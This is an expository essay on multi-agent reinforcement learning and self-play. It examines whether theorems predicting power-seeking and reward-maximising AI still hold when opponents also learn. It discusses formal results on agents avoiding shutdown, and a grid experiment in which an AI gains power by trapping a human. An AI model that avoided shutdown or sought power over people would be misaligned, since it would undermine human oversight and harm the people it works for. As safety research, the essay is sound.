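# What Training Selects When Other Learners Are Part of the Environment

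## Optimal policies, best responses and what changes when opponents learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn numerical reward. Its basic theory describes one agent in an environment whose rules stay fixed. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends on how the others act. Developers often use self-play for this training, in which an agent's opponents or partners are current or past copies of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists Go, chess, poker and video games among the domains where self-play has produced agents that play beyond human expertise.

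Several predictions in AI safety, such as the prediction that training ends in policies that maximise reward or seek power, come from single-agent theory. They depend on its central concept, the optimal policy, and it is not obvious whether they still hold when opponents also learn.

### One learner in a fixed environment

The standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's return is the discounted sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected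 return.

If the states and actions are finite in number and γ is below 1, an optimal policy always exists. The proof runs through the value of a state, meaning the best expected return from that state onward, which has to satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Here T is the transition probability and R the reward. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at the values multiplies the largest gap between them by at most γ. Repeating the step therefore makes every initial guess converge to the same solution, and a policy that picks the maximising action in each state achieves those values. Ties can leave several optimal policies, but they all have the same value, and each is optimal from every starting state.

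The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives the example of a Mars rover that has to reach its base. Driving straight down a steep slope gives a reward of 10 half the time and −10 the other half, when the rover is wrecked, so the expected return is 0. The longer route passes two sites. Each of the first two legs gives a reward of −1 if it succeeds and −3 if the rover gets stuck, which happens with probability 0.1 on the first leg and 0.2 on the second. The last leg gives 10. With a discount factor γ of 0.95, the expected return is 10 from the second site, 0.8 × (−1 + 9.5) − 0.6 = 6.2 from the first, and 4.1 from the start, so the longer route is optimal. If γ is below about 0.5, the slope is optimal. The optimal policy therefore depends on the rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, but once these are fixed, nothing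 the rover learns can change it.

### Adding a second learner

A Markov game, which many authors call a stochastic game, extends the model to several agents. Each agent has its own actions and its own reward function, and both the next state and the rewards depend on the joint action, the combination of everyone's choices. The expected return of agent i is now a function Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) of its own policy and of the policies of all the others. It has no maximum over πᵢ alone until someone says what π₋ᵢ is. What takes the place of the optimal policy is the best response, a policy with the highest expected reward against one particular set of policies of the other agents:

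BRᵢ(π₋ᵢ) = arg max over πᵢ of Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

Freezing the others brings the old theory back. If their policies stay constant, agent i can treat their behaviour as part of the environment, with transition probabilities

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ over a₋ᵢ of T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) × Πⱼ πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

The rewards average out in the same way, so agent i faces an ordinary Markov decision process, whose optimal policy is the best response. If opponents react to earlier moves, the process is Markov only if the state includes those moves. One of the algorithms in DiGiovanni and Zell's *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) handles such opponents this way. When the others learn, the πⱼ in the formula change, and so does the decision process that agent i faces.

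Matching pennies shows how much the best response can change. Two players each lay down a coin. If the coins show the same face, the first player, the matcher, wins 1 from the second; if they differ, the second wins 1 from the matcher. Against an opponent who plays heads with probability p, heads earns the matcher p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, and tails earns 1 − 2p.

| Opponent plays heads | Always heads earns | Always tails earns | A fair coin earns | Best response |
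|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | Always heads |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | Anything |
| 40% | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | Always tails |
| 0% | −1 | +1 | 0 | Always tails |

The best reply to an opponent who plays 60% heads is to play heads every time. Copying the opponent's frequencies would earn only 0.04. As the opponent drifts from 51% heads to 49%, the best reply switches from always heads to always tails. Always playing heads is optimal against the first opponent in the table, but it does as badly as any policy can against the last, whose policy is the best response to it.

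In a coordination game, the players want the same thing. Suppose two agents each choose convention A or B, such as which side of the road to drive on, and each earns 10 if they agree and 0 if they don't. Against a partner who picks A 60% of the time, A earns 6 on average and B earns 4; at 40%, the numbers swap. The best response switches at 50%, as it does for the matcher in matching pennies. But the other player in matching pennies does best by mismatching, while here both players do best by matching. Whichever convention has an early lead therefore tends to extend it, even though neither is better than the other.

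### Three different problems

The complaint that there is no optimal policy once others learn can mean at least three things.

There may be no policy that is best against all opponents. This follows from the payoffs, even before anyone has learned anything. In matching pennies, a policy that was best against everyone would have to always play heads against one opponent and always play tails against another. A policy that adapts to earlier rounds will do better than a fixed one over a long match, but it must choose its first move before seeing its opponent play, and either choice is wrong against some opponent. Some games are also non-transitive, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the policies can't even be ranked from best to worst.

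A game can have several equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, each a best response to the others. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite one-shot game has at least one. One can check a candidate by fixing every agent's policy but one, computing the optimal policy for the remaining agent, and seeing whether it gains by switching, then repeating this for each agent. Matching pennies has a single equilibrium, in which both players toss fair coins. The coordination game has three: both play A, both play B, or both toss coins, which gives each an average of only 5. So even if agents are certain to reach an equilibrium, that isn't enough to predict which one. Two agents that learned different conventions in separate training runs would get nothing when paired.

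Learners also don't reliably find the better equilibrium when one exists. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters earn 4 each if both hunt the stag and 2 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Both matching choices are equilibria, but stag is the better choice only if the partner hunts it more than two-thirds of the time. Early in training, when a partner still acts more or less at random, hare earns 2.5 on average and stag earns 2. Albrecht and colleagues describe how this difference can lead agents that learn independently to settle on the hare equilibrium. Games that repeat without end can have many more equilibria. The "folk theorems" show that, if players are patient enough, almost any achievable division of payoffs can be an equilibrium so long as each player gets at least what the others could hold them to.

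The remaining possibility is that learning never settles. Whether it settles depends on the learning rule as well as the game, so the list of equilibria isn't enough to tell. Each agent's update changes the environment of the others, so the conditions that guarantee convergence for a single learner no longer suffice, and some learning rules cycle. This problem can appear without the other two. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, one action is best against every opponent and there is exactly one equilibrium. Yet Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), as summarised by Albrecht and colleagues, found that an idealised form of independent learning can behave chaotically in this game, and that its average reward is then higher than the equilibrium reward.

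### Games that keep an optimum

An optimum of some kind survives in several classes of game, though each time it is a weaker thing than the rover's.

A game with a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do, is closest to the single-agent case. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the opponent cooperates, defecting gives a player 0 and cooperating gives −1. If the opponent defects, defecting gives −3 and cooperating gives −5. Defecting is always the best response, so the opponent's learning doesn't affect it. But when both players defect, each gets −3, whereas each would get −1 if both cooperated. Defection also stops being dominant when the game is repeated. DiGiovanni and Zell consider a repeated version, with different payoffs, against an opponent who copies the player's last move. Always defecting then earns 1 per round, while cooperating earns 3.

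If all agents share one reward, we can treat the team as a single agent that chooses joint actions. The problem is then a Markov decision process again, with an optimal joint policy. If every agent sees the full state, this policy splits into one policy per agent, but with partial views the split may be impossible. Even when the joint policy is optimal for the team, one agent's part of it may do badly with different partners. In the coordination game, "play A" is half of an optimal solution, but it earns 10 or 0 depending on the partner.

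Two-player zero-sum games, in which the players' payoffs always add up to zero, have a minimax value, the highest expected return a player can guarantee against any opponent. It equals the lowest return to which the opponent can hold that player. John von Neumann proved this equality for finite one-shot games in 1928, and Lloyd Shapley extended it to discounted Markov games in 1953. Nash equilibria and minimax solutions coincide in these games and all have the same value, so having several of them does little harm. In matching pennies the value is 0, and a player can guarantee it by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. Against an opponent who plays heads 60% of the time, this policy still earns 0, while always playing heads would earn the matching player 0.2 a round. A minimax policy is optimal against the worst case, but training that rewards wins against the current opponents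 does not directly favor it.

Outside these games, a player can still compute a guaranteed minimum, but it may be well below what the player could get. In the coordination game, tossing a coin guarantees an expected payoff of 5, half of what a player gets under either convention.

### Forms of self-play

The simplest form of self-play pits a policy against its current version. The roles must be similar enough for one policy to fill both; in chess, the program can rotate the board and swap the colours. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, started from random parameters and played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a report on training agents for the video game StarCraft II, explains that a learner can treat its sampled opponent as part of the environment, so ordinary single-agent methods will train an approximate best response to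 it. But when a policy plays its current version, the opponent changes whenever the learner does, though it may not improve.

Training against past copies slows that movement. The training program stores earlier versions of the policy and draws opponents from the store. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) calls one variant δ-uniform self-play, in which the current policy joins the store after every episode. Its designers wanted a policy that consistently beats random older versions of itself. The policy is now trained toward a best response to a mix of its past versions. In matching pennies, if the stored opponents play heads 60% of the time on average, the matcher should play heads, even if the latest copy has already moved to tails.

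Population training maintains several policies at once and can use a separate population for each role, so it also suits asymmetric and general-sum games (those whose payoffs need not add up to a fixed number). The program repeatedly scores the policies against one another, then alters them or adds new ones. Policy space response oracles, one family of these methods, tabulate the average results between all current policies, solve that table as a game, typically for a Nash equilibrium, and train a new best response to the resulting mixture. In Albrecht and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors example, one player starts with only rock and the other with only paper. By the fifth generation, both populations contain all three moves and the solution plays each a third of the time. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey of these methods, cautiously states that training against a diverse mixture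 "can potentially enhance the robustness" of the new policy.

### What the predictions took from the optimum

Arguments from optimality usually have two steps, showing that optimal policies have some property and then assuming that training comes close to an optimal policy. The prediction that trained systems will be reward-maximising, meaning that they obtain as much reward as any policy could in their setting, is roughly the second step alone. (Whether such a system also chooses its actions because it expects them to be rewarded is a separate question.) The prediction that trained systems will seek power uses both steps. POWER, Alexander Turner's formal measure of an agent's ability to achieve many different goals, averages the best attainable reward over a distribution of reward functions. In a Markov game, the best attainable reward depends on what the other agents do.

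Three notions might replace the optimum. One is the Nash equilibrium. Another is exploitability, which in a two-player zero-sum game is how much more than the value of the game a best-responding opponent can win against a policy. The third is population-relative fitness, a policy's average score against the policies in the training population. A policy can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. In matching pennies, a matcher that always plays heads against a population that plays heads 60% of the time has the highest fitness possible in that population, but it is as exploitable as a policy in this game can be and belongs to no equilibrium. Which of these facts, if any, would have let someone predict what training produces?

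## The case that power-seeking survives without a fixed optimum

The leading mathematical argument that trained systems will seek power is about a single agent in a fixed environment. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Part of this result plausibly carries over when other agents are present, since an agent can still be in a better or worse position to get what it wants, whatever that is. How much carries over depends on what the other agents do and whether they keep changing.

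### POWER and "most reward functions"

To define POWER, Turner and colleagues represent a goal by a reward function R that assigns a number to each state, and the goals an agent might have by a probability distribution D over such functions. The POWER of a state s is then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from D, and V\* is the value of s to an agent that follows an optimal policy for R. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front turns a discounted sum into a kind of average per step, which keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1.

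Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever, as after a shutdown, has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to one other state gets the better of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER.

We can use this definition to predict what an agent will do by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent can shut down or stay on, and if it stays on, it can settle in state A or state B. It cares only about its average reward in the long run, so only where it ends up matters. Three different rewards, say 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six ways. Shutdown is optimal in the two assignments that give it the 3, and staying on is optimal in the other four. With a hundred states to settle in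 instead of two, shutdown would be optimal in only one of every 101 assignments.

The general theorem applies when the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the smaller set into part of the larger one. If the agent can't reach these states in some other way, the action with more options is optimal for most reward functions. The proof takes each reward function for which the action with fewer options is strictly better and swaps the rewards of the matching states, which produces a partner for which the action with more options is strictly better. No two reward functions share a partner, so the action with fewer options can't be strictly better for more than half of all reward functions.

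"Most" has a narrow meaning here. For any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. Every permutation counts equally, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

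Turner and colleagues' results on shutdown apply to agents that maximise average reward. In Pac-Man, for example, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of ways for the game to continue. Under the same rules, most reward functions make it optimal not to die straight away. It isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER, though. They construct a small environment in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the second action is optimal twice as often.

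### Where the argument needs a fixed environment

The argument assumes optimality twice, once in V\* and again in the claim about which action the agent takes. Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and in an appendix they replace V\* with the value of the best policy the agent knows. In their example, an agent chooses between two regions. The first has three possible end states, but the agent can reach two of them only by finding a single action among an astronomical number. The second has two end states, both easy to find. An optimal agent has more POWER in the first region, but an agent that explores at random would in practice have more in the second.

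Later work relaxes the assumption that agents behave optimally. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli use a weaker condition, which many imperfect decision procedures meet: changing a parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's choice from one set of outcomes to another. In *Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (2023), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar consider the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Assuming the agent has learned one of these goals, they prove that it is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

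Neither paper adds a second learner, and adding one causes a different problem. The pairing argument swaps the agent's rewards and leaves everything else unchanged. But if an opponent has learned to respond to the agent, an agent with different rewards would have faced a different opponent. In the example with A and B, suppose the opponent has learned which of the two states the agent prefers and blocks it. Staying on now leads to the worse of A and B. With rewards of 3, 2 and 1, this beats shutdown only if shutdown is worth 1, so shutdown is optimal in four of the six assignments, which reverses the majority. If the opponent always blocked A regardless of the agent's preference, staying on and shutdown would each be optimal in three assignments. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its conditions no longer hold, but the single-agent majority can't be assumed in a game against an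 opponent that adapts.

Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they write that they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER disempowers others.

### POWER when there are other players

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, takes up this question in a project that Turner mentored. The setting is a one-shot Bayesian game, in which each player receives a type, which determines its reward function, and all players then choose actions at once. Everyone knows the distribution from which the types come. If σ is the full set of strategies and σ₋ᵢ the strategies of everyone except player i, then

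POWERᵢ(σ) = E[max over aᵢ of uᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)]

where uᵢ is the reward that player i expects from action aᵢ if its type is tᵢ, and E averages over the types that player i might have. In words, POWER is the best reward a player could get on average if the others kept playing as they do. Turner had first considered measuring it against opponents who do their worst, whatever goal the player has, but decided that this wasn't quite right. In a one-shot game, he reasoned, the other players' strategies take the place that the current state has in the single-agent definition.

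In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to some number c. The theorem is that their POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c if and only if σ is a Nash equilibrium.

The proof takes a few lines. Let Uᵢ(σ) be the reward that player i actually expects when everyone follows σ. For each type, the best available action earns at least as much as what the player is doing now, so

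POWERᵢ(σ) ≥ Uᵢ(σ)

and the two sides are equal exactly when player i's strategy is a best response to the others. Adding this up over all players gives

Σᵢ POWERᵢ(σ) ≥ Σᵢ Uᵢ(σ) = c

because the rewards add up to c however the game goes. None of the differences POWERᵢ(σ) − Uᵢ(σ) can be negative. Their sum is therefore zero only if each of them is zero, which means that every player is playing a best response and σ is a Nash equilibrium.

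In matching pennies, each player has only one possible reward function, so calculating POWER requires no averaging over reward functions. Suppose both players always play heads. The matcher wins 1 and can't do better, so the matcher's POWER is 1. The other player loses 1 but could win 1 by switching to tails, so that player's POWER is also 1. Their POWER adds up to 2, although their payoffs add up to 0. When both players toss fair coins, neither can average more than 0 by switching strategies, so their POWER adds up to 0. More generally, if the matcher plays heads with probability p and the other player with probability q, the matcher's POWER is |2q − 1| and the other player's is |2p − 1|.

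Stavrianos gives the example of two beginners at chess. Only one of them can win, but against play that weak, either of them would win by playing optimally, so both have the power to win. As they get better, each loses the chance to profit from the other's mistakes. Stavrianos calls the general idea "power-scarcity", meaning that in games with several agents, one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. (In a two-player zero-sum game, the amount by which the sum exceeds c is also the two players' combined exploitability.)

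### What the theorem leaves open about learning

The theorem compares sets of strategies and doesn't involve a learning process. Stavrianos draws a conclusion about learning from it, that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. In the discussion below the post, he explains this by saying that improving one's own actions has no effect on one's own POWER but reduces the POWER of opponents. The part about one's own POWER follows from the definition. The part about opponents can fail, even in matching pennies:

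| Matcher plays heads | Opponent plays heads | Matcher earns | Matcher's POWER | Opponent's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 60% | +0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 0% | −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Between the first and second rows, the matcher improves by switching from a fair coin to its best response, which is always playing heads. This raises the opponent's POWER from 0 to 1, because a player who always plays heads is easy to beat. The opponent then improves by always playing tails, and the sum rises again, to 2. If the players keep taking turns switching to their best responses, they cycle through the four combinations of heads and tails, and the sum stays at 2. POWER becomes scarce if learning approaches an equilibrium, but the theorem gives no reason to think it will.

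The restriction to constant-sum games is also severe. In a two-player constant-sum game, a player who knows its own reward function also knows the other's, since the two must add up to c. So the average in the definition runs only over pairs of exactly opposed goals. The inequality between POWER and actual reward still holds in other games, but the total reward on the right-hand side now changes with the strategies, and players can gain or lose POWER together. In the coordination game with two conventions, each agent has a POWER of 5 when both toss coins and 10 once they settle on a convention, and both situations are equilibria. (The coin-tossing equilibrium is a counterexample to Stavrianos's suspicion that when all players have identical rewards, the sum equals the best case for each of them.) In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, POWER falls from 0 to −3 for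 both players as they go from mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

The commenter adamShimi raised a more basic objection. He found it obvious that if one player plays better in a constant-sum game, the others have less room to get what they want, and he wrote that the theorem puts this into formal terms. Turner replied that the result hadn't been obvious to him. He had at first expected the players' POWER to add up to a constant whatever they did, and was surprised that it didn't. He also valued being able to prove the intuitive conclusion with a notion of POWER that mirrors the one in the single-agent theorems. adamShimi was partly persuaded, after realising that he had misread POWER as something like the chance that a player will win. But he observed that applying the definition requires knowing the other players' strategies, which creates "a whole new complex problem of inferring strategies".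 This seems to me the more serious point for predictions about training, because training has yet to determine those strategies.

Holding the other agents' strategies fixed also leaves out an agent's influence over them. Turner gives the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel has fewer options, but forces the other to swerve. Turner treated this kind of power as out of scope. It could matter a good deal among learners, since an agent's behaviour in training affects what its opponents learn to do.

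### Identical and independent goals on a grid

Most agents have goals that are neither identical nor exactly opposed. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, computed POWER for such cases by simulating two agents moving around a grid, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. They drew a reward function for each agent and computed an optimal policy for the human while the AI moved at random. They then froze that policy and computed an optimal policy for the AI against it. They repeated this for many pairs of reward functions and averaged each agent's value at every combination of positions, which let them check whether the positions that were good for one agent were also good for the other.

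The human's POWER here is the value of the frozen policy after the AI has adapted to it, which differs from what Stavrianos means by the term. The human could often do better by changing policy.

On a three-by-three grid, the two agents, a human and an AI, can occupy 81 combinations of positions. When their goals were identical, the correlation between their POWER was 1, because both received the same rewards at the same moments. When their goals were independent, so that the correlation between their rewards was 0, the correlation between their POWER was about −0.5. The human had the least POWER when the AI stood in the centre, where the AI had the most options. When the two cases were mixed, the correlation between their POWER rose to zero only when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2, although this figure depends on how the cases are mixed.

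The agents conflict even though they can pass through each other and neither can block the other's way, because of how the experiment defines goals. A reward function assigns a random number to each combination of positions, so each agent cares where the other one stands. If each agent cared only about its own position, its POWER would depend only on its own cell, and the correlation across all combinations would be exactly zero. So the conflict requires both independent goals and preferences about the same things. The second condition is plausible for a human and an AI that share a world, but it is an assumption.

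The researchers then moved to a 31-cell maze, kept the agents' goals independent, and varied how far ahead the agents looked and whether they could occupy the same cell. The correlations between the agents' POWER were as follows.

| Discount factor | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Barring the agents from sharing a cell made short-sighted agents less opposed and far-sighted agents more opposed. Short-sighted agents both lost options when they stood side by side, so both were better off apart. With far-sighted agents, the AI's POWER was highest in the positions from which it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Evidence of this option appeared fairly abruptly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9, which surprised the researchers.

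Freezing the human restores the fixed environment of the single-agent theory, so the AI has an optimal policy again. Harris and simonsdsuo chose this design because, if both agents adapted, the definition would have to use their values at a Nash equilibrium. A game can have several equilibria, so POWER would not be well defined. They justify the freeze by assuming that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than a human that the human would seem to stand still. They acknowledge that the definition is therefore of little use for two roughly equal opponents, such as chess players, and that it describes the limit in which the AI is dominant better than the period before that.

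Self-play is closer to the case the experiment leaves out, because the learner's opponent is a copy that learns just as fast. The experiment does match a single best-response step in population training, but in the next generation the trapped player would get to respond and might learn to stay out of the corridor. Because the experiment stops before then, it shows how an optimiser can exploit a player trained without it, but doesn't test whether the advantage would survive further training.

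### How much follows about behaviour

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) sets aside the reinforcement learning framework and considers an agent that maximises expected utility in a finite decision tree. The agent's utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike. Power is the range of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes) that the agent can bring about. If one choice offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely to take it. If the choice expands the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it.

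This vindicates part of the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents are likely to choose. The proof uses a choice between two kinds of influence over ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one outcome and face an even lottery over the other nine, or raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, with each of the others at 1/12. An agent that is happy with everything except one outcome will rule that outcome out, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that wants only one outcome will raise its probability, which gives it an expected utility of 1/4 instead of 1/9. We can't say which option gives more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, without knowing something about what the agents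 want.

Tarsney thinks the prediction is stronger for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any agent that maximises expected utility would find such power attractive, unless it is already doing very well or trying would mean giving up too much. When many agents compete and none can hope for anything close to absolute power, the usefulness of power "may end up telling us relatively little" about what agents will do. Self-play training mostly resembles this second case, at least in competitive games between equals, because an opponent of similar skill can usually resist. But a system trained this way may later meet much weaker agents, and near-absolute power could then be within its reach for the first time.

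Power need not come at others' expense either. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza who all want the same toppings but are so deferential that any of them could change the order just by suggesting it. Given how the others would respond, each of them has absolute power. Tarsney adds that power probably does come at least partly at others' expense when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, but he leaves the formal conditions for future work.

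Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical and focuses on the original theorem. He argues that Turner and colleagues show less than the argument for AI catastrophe requires, which is that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Their theorem is about being in a good position to achieve one's goals, which an agent that aims to benefit people or save whales would also want.

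Thorstad also shows how much depends on the way one counts states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the example with shutdown, A and B, splitting shutdown into three such states would make one of the three optimal in three-fifths of all assignments. Either developers could then make agents safe by offering them a Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second answer but notes that it undermines the original argument, which also relied on counting states. I think this is a strong objection to treating the majority as a probability. It is a weaker objection to the idea that a particular agent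 with an unfinished task has a reason to avoid shutdown, because that idea never depended on counting states.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do with those values permuted among the states has no direct bearing on its behaviour. The permuted values would matter if training could easily have produced them instead, but the model of Turner and colleagues includes neither training nor the learning of values. Thorstad gives the example of someone who helps an old woman across the street. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, and most permutations of the helper's values would favour harming her, but it doesn't follow that the helper could easily have become a robber.

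The objection is especially strong for self-play. A program that learns chess by playing itself is rewarded for winning, so we know which permutation the designers chose. With that one reward function, POWER reduces to the best result available against the current opponent, which adds little to the observation that good players look for winning positions. Uncertainty about goals returns only if the system may have learned to aim at something other than its reward. Krakovna and Kramar's set of goals consistent with training is then a better starting point than all permutations. But when the opponents are learning too, they also determine which situations come up in training, and therefore which goals would have earned the same rewards.

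## The case that training still favours reward-maximisers, and the case against

People who predict that training produces reward-maximisers often combine a claim about behaviour (systems will obtain as much reward as possible) with a claim about aims (they will act for the sake of reward). Convergence theorems support the first claim. The usual argument for the second is that training selects whatever scores well, and a system that wants reward will score well almost anywhere.

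### The convergence argument

The standard theorem concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one entry for every pair of a state and an action. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. After each step, the learner moves one entry towards what it has just observed:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)]

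Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Under certain conditions, the table converges with probability one to the optimal values, and choosing the action with the highest entry in each state is then an optimal policy.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists the conditions for convergence. The sets of states and actions must be finite, and the rewards must be bounded. The learner must try every action in every state infinitely often. For each state-action pair, the learning rates must sum to infinity while their squares sum to a finite number, as with a rate of 1/n on the nth visit. Such rates make the steps large enough in total to correct any bad initial estimate, but shrink them fast enough for random noise to average out.

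The notation already assumes a fixed environment, so the list doesn't include one. In the version of the theorem in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the optimal values are the only solution to a Bellman equation with one transition function and one reward function. If other agents' learning keeps changing these functions, there is no single table of optimal values to converge to.

The learning rates that make the theorem work can make the problem worse by slowing the learner's response to change. Suppose the matcher in matching pennies uses a rate of 1/n, so that each entry is the average of past results. During the matcher's first 1,000 plays of heads, the opponent plays heads 60% of the time, and the entry for heads comes close to +0.2. The opponent then switches to 40% heads. Playing heads now loses 0.2 a round on average, but the matcher must play it about 1,000 more times before the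 entry falls to zero. With a constant learning rate, the entry would fall sooner. But the squares of a constant rate add up to infinity, so the entries would keep fluctuating even if the opponent stopped changing.

The requirement of endless exploration is a problem even for a single learner. The Mars rover would have to keep driving down the steep slope, however often it wrecked itself. A program that learns chess by self-play can start again after every loss, but it will never visit every position even once. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, Turner has argued that such premises are too narrow to apply to future systems.

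*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that interacting Bayesian learners of a certain kind converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium. But an equilibrium can leave every player worse off than another outcome would, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Environments that respond to the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose environment depends on their policy as well as their actions. It gives the example of a self-driving car that decides at random each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same every day. The car presumably does better on careful days, since having fewer accidents makes up for slower journeys. But if the manufacturer then makes all its cars careful, other drivers find out and start cutting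 in front of them. The daily experiment measured the value of driving carefully under a mixed policy, which differs from the value of a policy of always driving carefully.

Self-play against the current version of a policy is an environment of this kind, because any change to the policy also changes the opponent.

The central result concerns value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. If such a learner's policy converges, it must converge to a "ratifiable" policy, one that takes only actions with the highest expected reward given that the agent follows that policy. This is because the environment would converge along with the policy, so with enough exploration the value estimates would become accurate. If some action were better than one the policy still took, the learner would shift towards the better action, which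 means the policy hadn't converged.

A ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds continuously to the policy. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it forms a Nash equilibrium with itself. A ratifiable policy need not be optimal. In Newcomb's problem, an agent takes either the first of two boxes or both, and a predictor has put money in the first only if it expects the agent to leave the second. In Bell and colleagues' version, if the agent takes one box with probability q, taking one box pays 10q on average and taking both pays 10q + 5. The policy earns 5 + 5q on average, so the optimal policy is always to take one box, which earns 10. But taking both pays 5 more at every value of q, so the learner can converge only to always taking both, which earns 5.

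The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy has the same structure. Two copies earn the most reward if both always cooperate, but defection is dominant, so value-based learning can converge only to defection. A learner in this setting therefore can't end up maximising reward.

Bell and colleagues' simplest example of a learner that never converges uses the Death in Damascus problem. A traveller can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and earns 10 for avoiding Death and 0 for meeting him. Death can predict the traveller's policy, but not how a coin will land. If the traveller stays with probability p, Death also goes to Damascus with probability p. Staying then earns 10(1 − p) on average and fleeing earns 10p. These are equal only at p = 1/2, so tossing a fair coin is the only ratifiable policy. It is also optimal, because the policy earns 20p(1 − p) on average, which peaks at 5 when p = 1/2.

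Now suppose the traveller is an ε-greedy learner, which chooses the action with the higher estimate with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. With ε at 0.1, it can follow only the policies in the first and last rows below.

| Traveller's policy | Damascus earns | Aleppo earns | Policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% Damascus | 1 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Fair coin | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 90% Aleppo | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |

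While the traveller favours Damascus, its estimate for Damascus falls towards 1 and its estimate for Aleppo rises towards 9. Once the estimates cross, it favours Aleppo, and they start to move back. Exploring less makes the traveller more predictable, so with ε at 0.01 it earns only about 0.2. Even if it spends half its time in each city over the long run, Death nearly always finds it, because Death responds to its current policy. The numbers are the same for two copies of one policy if each earns 10 when they choose different cities and 0 when they choose the same one.

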